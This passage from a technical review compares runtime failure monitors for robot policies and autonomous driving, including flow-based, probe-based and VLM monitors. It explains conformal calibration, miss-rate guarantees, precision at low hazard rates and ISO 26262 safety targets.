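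Including the task in c matters because the same movement can be right for one instruction and wrong for another. For example, placing a book in the left compartment of a desk organiser is an error if the instruction was to put it in the back one.

The team compared RC-NF with three VLMs on simulated errors, giving the VLMs a prompt adapted from Sentinel's. The table gives the AUC, the probability that a randomly chosen abnormal moment gets a higher score than a randomly chosen normal one. Guessing would give 0.5.

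| Error | RC-NF | GPT-5 | Gemini 2.5 Pro | Claude Sonnet 4.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gripper stays open | 0.93 | 0.91 | 0.86 | 0.88 |
| Object slips from the gripper | 0.92 | 0.89 | 0.86 | 0.86 |
| Arm moves towards the wrong compartment | 0.97 | 0.49 | 0.52 | 0.53 |
| **Average over the tests** | 0.93 | 0.85 | 0.82 | 0.82 |

GPT-5 nearly matched RC-NF on the gripper errors, but none of the VLMs did better than chance when the arm headed for the wrong compartment. RC-NF had an advantage in this comparison because it had learned from 50 demonstrations of each task, while the VLMs had only a task description and small images taken once a second. Still, demonstrations are usually available for a robot that learned by imitation, so a designer could often use this advantage.

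RC-NF takes about 87 milliseconds per frame on a consumer graphics card. In a test on a real robot, a drawer closed while the arm was bringing a ball to it. Without RC-NF, the policy continued and failed, but with RC-NF the arm stopped and a person or a planning program could provide new instructions. The system still uses a VLM, Gemini 2.5 Pro, once at the start to locate the objects named in the task.

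### Progress Probes: reading the policy's own state

In *Progress Probes P^2*, Bhardwaj, Duan and colleagues (2026) trained a linear probe on the internal activations of π0.5, an open vision-language-action model for robots, to estimate how much of the task remains. The training data needs no human labeling because the share remaining at time t in a successful run of length T is 1 − t/T.

During a new run, the monitor compares the probe's estimate r(t) with the share that should remain if the task takes its usual time μ:

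s(t) = r(t) − (1 − t/μ).

Suppose a task usually takes 20 seconds. After 10 seconds, half of it should remain. If the probe estimates that 0.8 of the task remains, the score is 0.3, so the robot is well behind. The monitor raises an alarm when the score exceeds a threshold, and it ignores robots that are ahead of schedule.

The main comparison was with Robometer, a VLM with 4 billion parameters that specialises in rating robots' progress. The test covered 600 simulated runs, half of them failures. For the last two rows, each monitor's threshold allowed false alarms on 5% of successful runs.

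| Measure | Progress Probe | Robometer, untuned | Robometer, fine-tuned |
|---|---|---|---|
| Time per check | 0.026 ms | 550 ms | 550 ms |
| AUC over whole runs | 0.91 | 0.78 | 0.92 |
| Failures caught by the halfway point | 19% | 8% | 34% |
| Failures caught by the end | 64% | 33% | 72% |

The probe performed almost as well as the fine-tuned VLM without training on any failed runs. It is fast because it reads internal numbers that the policy computes anyway. Bhardwaj and colleagues say it is 5 to 20,000 times faster than an external model. The upper figure matches Robometer's time, but the lower one matches that of SAFE, which also reads the policy's internal numbers, so 20,000 is the relevant figure for a comparison with a VLM.

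On a real robot arm, the result depended heavily on the task. For stacking blocks, the probe's AUC for individual moments was 0.87, compared with 0.63 for the fine-tuned Robometer. For pouring coffee beans without spilling them, the probe's AUC was 0.26 and Robometer's was 0.53. Bhardwaj and colleagues suggest that a spill changes only a small part of the image and can happen while the arm moves normally, so the policy's internal state may hardly change. The probe's low score on pouring may also be partly due to chance, because each task had only 20 runs and probes trained only on other tasks averaged 0.84 on pouring.

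The study also tested STAC, Sentinel's consistency check, on π0.5. STAC's AUC in simulation was 0.48, no better than guessing, although it had worked well on diffusion policies. A consistency check that works for one policy may therefore be useless for another.

### What each monitor can and cannot detect

A VLM given video can judge a new task from its description alone. It can also detect things outside the task and explain what went wrong, which helps in choosing a remedy. RC-NF and the progress probe produce only a number. RC-NF tracks only the task's objects, so it would have no direct way to detect a person's hand near the gripper. The probe can show that the robot has fallen behind, but not why. It also needs access to the policy's internal state, which the maker of a closed system may not provide.

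RC-NF and the probe can detect departures from normal execution that a VLM may overlook or report too late. RC-NF's advantage was clearest in the direction of movement, where all three VLMs failed. The probe tracks how far the policy's internal state has advanced through the task, which no camera can show.

Their speed advantage is smaller against a VLM trained to detect failures. In *RoboMonitor*, Ajith, Narayanan and colleagues (2026) trained a VLM on 25 hours of robot recordings and then fine-tuned it on labelled runs of four tasks. It needs only the instruction and the camera images, and it answers in about 0.2 seconds. It caught 15 of 18 failures in 40 real trials of packing reels, and 11 of 12 in 40 simulated trials of sorting tools, without triggering any unnecessary recoveries. Gemini Robotics ER 2, a general robotics model given only a few examples in its prompt, was much weaker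 at detecting failures.

The purple spatula would be a good test for all of these monitors. If the policy mistakes the spatula for a block and drops it into a bowl, its internal state may reflect normal progress, so the probe may not raise an alarm. RC-NF might, because the real block has not moved with the gripper. A VLM could identify the mistake if it recognises the spatula in the video.

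## Can the rate of missed hazards be guaranteed?

The thresholds described so far mostly come from normal scenes or successful runs. AESOP's threshold, for example, limits false alarms on familiar scenes but not how many hazards the monitor misses. Conformal prediction, a statistical method, can limit misses by setting the threshold from past cases that turned out to be dangerous. Luo, Zhao and colleagues applied it to warnings for drivers and for a robot that grasps objects in *Sample-Efficient Safety Assurances using Conformal Prediction* (2021). Marques, Fang and colleagues used it to calibrate VLMs that check a car's planned path in *Localized Conformal Safety Monitoring with Vision-Language Models for Autonomous Driving* (October 2026).

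### A threshold from past dangers

Suppose a monitor estimates the probability p that a scene is unsafe. Engineers take nine past cases that really were unsafe and give each the score r = 1 − p, so a high score means that the monitor failed to recognise the danger. With invented numbers:

| Past unsafe case | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 | 9 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Estimated probability** | 0.95 | 0.90 | 0.84 | 0.77 | 0.70 | 0.62 | 0.51 | 0.35 | 0.12 |
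| **Score** | 0.05 | 0.10 | 0.16 | 0.23 | 0.30 | 0.38 | 0.49 | 0.65 | 0.88 |

The engineers choose the miss rate α they are willing to accept, here 20%. The threshold is the k-th smallest score, where

k = ⌈(n + 1)(1 − α)⌉ = ⌈10 × 0.8⌉ = 8.

The brackets mean rounding up. The eighth score is 0.65, so the monitor flags every new case with a score of 0.65 or less, meaning an estimated probability of at least 0.35 that the case is unsafe. It raises an alarm even in some cases that it rates as probably safe, because past experience does not rule out "unsafe".

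This works because, if a new unsafe case arises in the same way as the nine old ones, its score is equally likely to rank anywhere from first to tenth among the ten. The monitor misses it only if it ranks ninth or tenth, which has a probability of 2 in 10. This holds even if the estimated probabilities are inaccurate.

The guarantee requires enough past unsafe cases. With only nine scores, a 5% miss rate would make k equal to 10, so the monitor would have to flag everything. For a miss rate of α, a useful threshold needs at least 1/α − 1 unsafe cases, which is 19 for 5%. Luo and colleagues found that about 30 were enough in practice.

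### Why safe and unsafe cases need separate thresholds

The same calculation works for the label "safe". The monitor then reports every label it cannot rule out, so its output can be "safe", "unsafe", both or neither. Any output that includes "unsafe" triggers an alarm.

Using one threshold for both labels would be simpler, but the monitor can then meet the overall error rate while missing most hazards. For example, a model might call nearly everything safe when 90 of 100 past cases are safe and 10 are unsafe. If the score is 1 minus the probability the model gave to the correct label, all the safe cases have low scores and all the unsafe ones have high scores. For an error rate of 10%, k is ⌈101 × 0.9⌉ = 91. The safe cases have the 90 lowest scores, so the threshold is the lowest score of any unsafe case. The monitor would include the correct label in 91 of the 100 cases but catch only one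 of the 10 unsafe ones.

With separate thresholds, the limit applies only to unsafe cases. It does not limit false alarms, which depend on how well the scores distinguish safe cases from unsafe ones.

### Checking planned paths in CARLA

Marques and colleagues tested the method on paths planned by SimLingo, a driving model built on a VLM. They gave the monitor the front camera image with the planned path drawn on it and prompted it to judge whether the path was safe. A path counted as unsafe if following it for 2.5 seconds caused a collision.

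The scenarios came from three families in *Fail2Drive* (Gerstenecker, Geiger and Renz, 2026), a collection of difficult CARLA drives designed to test driving models on unfamiliar situations. In the first family, the car ahead brakes hard. In the second, pedestrians walk along the car's lane, and SimLingo had hit them in 87% of that paper's tests. In the third, a wall blocks the road, usually with a photograph of a road printed on it. The printed wall is the clearest semantic anomaly of the three, and SimLingo sometimes drove as if the pictured road were real.

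Marques and colleagues calibrated two open models with 8 billion parameters each, Qwen3-VL and Cosmos-Reason2, for a miss rate of 10%. They tested them on 15,321 frames from scenarios that they had kept out of the calibration data. The table also shows what happened when they removed one part of the method at a time. Each cell gives recall, then the false positive rate:

| Version | Qwen | Cosmos |
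|---|---|---|
| Uncalibrated verdict | 4.6% / 0.3% | 39.1% / 1.9% |
| Full method | 89.6% / 51.8% | 88.4% / 44.5% |
| Without the probe | 99.2% / 95.6% | 99.6% / 99.0% |
| Without weighting similar scenes | 77.5% / 27.7% | 80.5% / 30.4% |
| Weighting, but on the full hidden state | 84.3% / 41.6% | 82.4% / 37.9% |
| One threshold for both labels | 70.9% / 15.4% | 66.7% / 11.9% |

Before calibration, Qwen missed almost every path that led to a collision. After calibration, it caught nine in ten but also flagged more than half of the safe paths.

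### The probe and the weighting of similar scenes

The probe estimates the probability of a collision from the model's hidden state, its internal numbers just before it answers. The monitor uses this estimate instead of the probability the model gives to the word "unsafe". Without the probe, the monitor had to flag at least 95.6% of the safe paths to catch nearly all the dangers. The hidden states thus contained information about collisions that the models' answers did not reflect, as Zhou also found in the construction-site images.

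Training the probe took 19,528 labelled frames, 2,615 of them unsafe. The rise from 4.6% to 89.6% therefore comes from both a new threshold and training on examples much like those in the test.

The second part of the method adapts the threshold to the scene, since a collision may be harder to predict in some scenes than in others. A program first compresses each hidden state to two numbers, so that every scene becomes a point on a map. Past case i then receives the weight

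wᵢ = e^(−dᵢ/h) / Σⱼ e^(−dⱼ/h),

where dᵢ is its distance from the new scene on the map and h controls how quickly the weight falls. A case at distance h counts 37% as much as an identical one, and a case at distance 3h only 5%. The local threshold is the score below which 90% of the weight lies.

This local threshold alone carries no guarantee. Marques and colleagues therefore used a second set of labelled frames, 856 of them unsafe, to measure how far each true score lay above or below its local threshold. They then corrected every local threshold by adding the k-th smallest difference.

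For Qwen, the weighting raised recall by 12 percentage points and the false positive rate by 24. In the test set, the monitor caught about 300 more unsafe frames and flagged about 3,100 more safe ones. The published results do not compare the versions at equal recall, so the weighting may have made the monitor more cautious without making it better at telling safe paths from unsafe ones. The map also raised recall, which was 5 to 6 points lower when the program measured distances between the full hidden states.

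### What happens when the new case really is new

The rank argument assumes that the new case and the calibration cases are exchangeable, meaning that reordering them would not change the probability of the data. A true novelty violates this assumption. If no calibration case resembles traffic lights on a truck, the calculation does not limit how often the monitor will miss them.

*Closing the Loop on Runtime Monitors with Fallback-Safe MPC* gives a formula for the damage. The 2023 paper calibrates a monitor that should raise an alarm by the time a robot's perception fails, and proves that

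miss rate ≤ δ + 1/(n + 1) + TV.

Here δ is the chosen risk, n is the number of past failures, and TV is the total variation distance between the old conditions and the new ones, which is 0 if they are identical and 1 if they have nothing in common. With δ = 0.09 and 99 past failures, the limit is 10% in unchanged conditions and 30% if TV is 0.2. Engineers cannot measure TV for hazards that nobody has recorded yet.

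Marques and colleagues acknowledge that their data violate the assumption, because neighbouring video frames are correlated and the test scenarios differ from the calibration scenarios. But they point out that the method still achieved close to 90% recall on unseen scenarios. If the assumption had held, the measured recall would have been between roughly 88% and 92% in nine tests out of ten, and both models fell within that range.

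This is useful evidence, but more for the full method than for the guarantee. The version without weighting has the same kind of guarantee, but it missed 22.5% of the dangers with Qwen and 19.5% with Cosmos, about twice the promised rate. The weighting closed that gap, but Marques and colleagues report that the results are sensitive to its settings, so another set of roads might need different ones.

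The test scenarios were also only partly new. The team split the data by individual scenario rather than by scenario family, so for a test scenario with a wall, the calibration data probably included similar ones. A harder test would calibrate the monitor on scenarios with braking cars and pedestrians, then test it on scenarios with walls. Gerstenecker and colleagues add that good results in CARLA are necessary but not sufficient for good results on real roads.

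### A guarantee that random numbers can meet

Even where the assumption holds, a monitor can have a low miss rate without recognising danger. Luo and colleagues replaced their grasping robot's score with random numbers, and the miss rate stayed within its limit. The monitor achieved this by raising an alarm for 90% to 95% of the successful grasps. With the original score, it had a miss rate of 5% and raised false alarms for only 11% of successful grasps.

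Their driver warning system did even better, with a false alarm rate well below 1% on recordings of real drives. It predicted where nearby road users would move and warned the driver if one would come too close, which is a much narrower task than recognising anything dangerous in an image.

Other monitors also raise more false alarms as recall rises. *TRIM* (Yatbaz, Koufos and Dianati, 2026) presents a monitor that does not use a language model. It reads the internal activity of a laser-based object detector and warns when the detector has probably missed a road user. On real drives, it wrongly flagged 24% of frames at 50% recall, 64% at 90% recall and 76% at 95% recall.

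The guarantee is also an average over cases. A monitor could catch nearly all hard braking but miss many walls and still keep its overall miss rate at 10%. Luo and colleagues point out that misses can also be correlated. This matters little to a driver who may face one such danger in a lifetime, but a company with a large fleet could see many vehicles fail at once. They found little sign of such clusters in their recorded drives.

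### One correct alarm in 580

About 16% of the test frames in CARLA showed an unsafe path. Such paths should be far rarer in ordinary driving, so the next table applies the calibrated Qwen's rates to a million paths of which one in 1,000 is unsafe:

| | Test set | A million paths |
|---|---|---|
| Unsafe paths | 2,489 | 1,000 |
| Safe paths | 12,832 | 999,000 |
| Correct alarms | 2,230 | 896 |
| False alarms | 6,647 | 517,482 |
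| **Share of alarms that are correct** | 25% | 0.17%, or about 1 in 580 |

Recall is the same in both columns, but the change can affect precision. The limit on misses still holds because the threshold is set using only unsafe cases. Luo and colleagues count this as an advantage of the method.

Calibration lowered precision because it made the models raise more alarms, both correct and false. Before calibration, Cosmos caught only 39.1% of the dangers, but about 80% of its alarms in the test set were correct. If only one path in 1,000 were unsafe, about one in 50 of those alarms would be correct.

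In roughly two-thirds of its alarms, the calibrated monitor could rule out neither "safe" nor "unsafe". Marques and colleagues suggest a different response to these doubtful alarms. The car might slow down instead of stopping, for instance, though even that would be impractical if it happened on a third of all frames.

### The semantic observer's safety targets

How many misses and false alarms are acceptable is a question for a safety analysis. Carmakers use ISO 26262, a standard for the safety of vehicle electronics. As *An Analysis of ISO 26262* (2017) explains, engineers list the hazardous events a system could cause, set a safety goal for each, and give it a level from A to D, where D demands the most rigorous work. Runwal and colleagues did this for their semantic observer:

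| Event | Level | Target |
|---|---|---|
| The observer misses a hazard | D | Recall of at least 90%, with a second means of detection |
| It triggers the backup system needlessly | B | Precision of at least 80%, with a filter for brief false alarms |
| It answers too late | B | At most 1 second |

The percentages are the team's own, although the standard does contain numerical limits. Texas Instruments (2020) lists a limit for level D of 10 failures per billion hours of operation. These limits cover random hardware faults, not design errors, so they do not apply to a model that misjudges a scene. A companion standard, ISO 21448, covers such misjudgements, according to *Performance Analysis of Out-of-Distribution Detection on Trained Neural Networks* (2022).

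Runwal and colleagues report that the observer met its precision target and fell 13 points short on recall, but these two results come from different experiments. The observer reached 82.8% precision and 47.0% recall on still images, and 37.8% precision and 77.3% recall on video. No single set-up came close to both targets. Runwal and colleagues state that the observer must not be the only safety layer until it meets the recall target.

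The precision target is also hard to interpret without a stated frequency of hazards. Damaged roads made up 79% of the still images, so a monitor with 90% recall could have flagged 86% of the clean roads and still reached 80% precision. If only one scene in 1,000 were hazardous, a monitor with the same recall could flag only about one safe scene in 4,400 and still reach that precision. At two checks per second, that would allow one false alarm every 37 minutes.

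Whether 90% recall is enough depends on the rest of the vehicle. *Self-driving car safety quantification via component-level analysis* (Vaicenavicius, Wiklund and colleagues, 2020) gives the example of a car that brakes for obstacles. The goal is less than one collision per 100,000 km, and the road has at most one obstacle per 100 km, so the car may miss no more than one obstacle in 1,000. With 90% recall, it would miss one in ten and could have a collision every 1,000 km. A monitor does not have to meet the one-in-1,000 limit alone, because its misses matter only when the driving system has also failed. But engineers can multiply the two miss rates only if the failures are independent, and a difficult scene could cause both systems to fail.

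### Requiring several alarms in a row

The filter in Runwal and colleagues' safety targets would activate the backup system only after a set number of consecutive alarms. If the errors in successive checks were independent, a rule requiring m alarms in a row would turn a false positive rate of f into fᵐ and a recall of R into Rᵐ. For the 16-bit version on video, this gives:

| Alarms required | False positive rate | Recall over the same checks |
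|---|---|---|
| 1 | 46.7% | 77.3% |
| 2 | 21.8% | 59.8% |
| 3 | 10.2% | 46.2% |
| 5 | 2.2% | 27.6% |

A hazard that stays in view gives the monitor more chances to produce such a run, so the real loss of recall could be smaller, though the warning would come later. A long drive also gives the monitor more chances to raise a false alarm.

But assuming independence is unrealistic. At two checks per second, the observer's successive five-second clips overlap almost completely, so a shadow that looks like a pothole in one will probably look like one in the next. If neighbouring checks always agreed, requiring five alarms would add a delay without changing either rate.

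The same problem affects the opposite argument, that a monitor with many chances to see a hazard will surely catch it. If three looks each miss 10% of hazards and their misses are independent, all three will miss only 0.1% of hazards. Vaicenavicius and colleagues show that when the dependence between looks is unknown, the only safe limit is the miss rate of the best single look, which is still 10%. As one indication of the real benefit of several frames, using four frames instead of one raised the AUC of Yatbaz and colleagues' monitor only from 0.686 to 0.704.

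A filter that requires three alarms in a row also changes the calibrated guarantee, because 90% recall on single frames does not imply 90% recall under that rule. If errors were independent, the calibrated Qwen would catch 72% of dangers under the rule, and with one unsafe path in 1,000, about one alarm in 194 would be correct.

One solution is to calibrate the complete rule, including the filter, on whole runs. *Closing the Loop on Runtime Monitors with Fallback-Safe MPC* takes a single score from each past run, at the first moment of failure. The runs can be independent even though the frames within each run are not. *SAFE* (2025) and *Failure Prediction at Runtime for Generative Robot Policies* (2025) also calibrate on whole robot runs, but they use successful ones. This limits the chance of any false alarm during a successful run but does not bound the miss rate.

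Calibrating on whole runs requires far more driving, because a run with a thousand frames counts as one case. Guaranteeing a miss rate of at most 10% requires at least nine independent runs with a hazard, and guaranteeing 0.1% requires 999. Marques and colleagues' 40,455 frames came from 30 scenarios. If each scenario supplied one unsafe case and the team used all 30 for calibration, the lowest miss rate they could guarantee without flagging everything would be about 3%.
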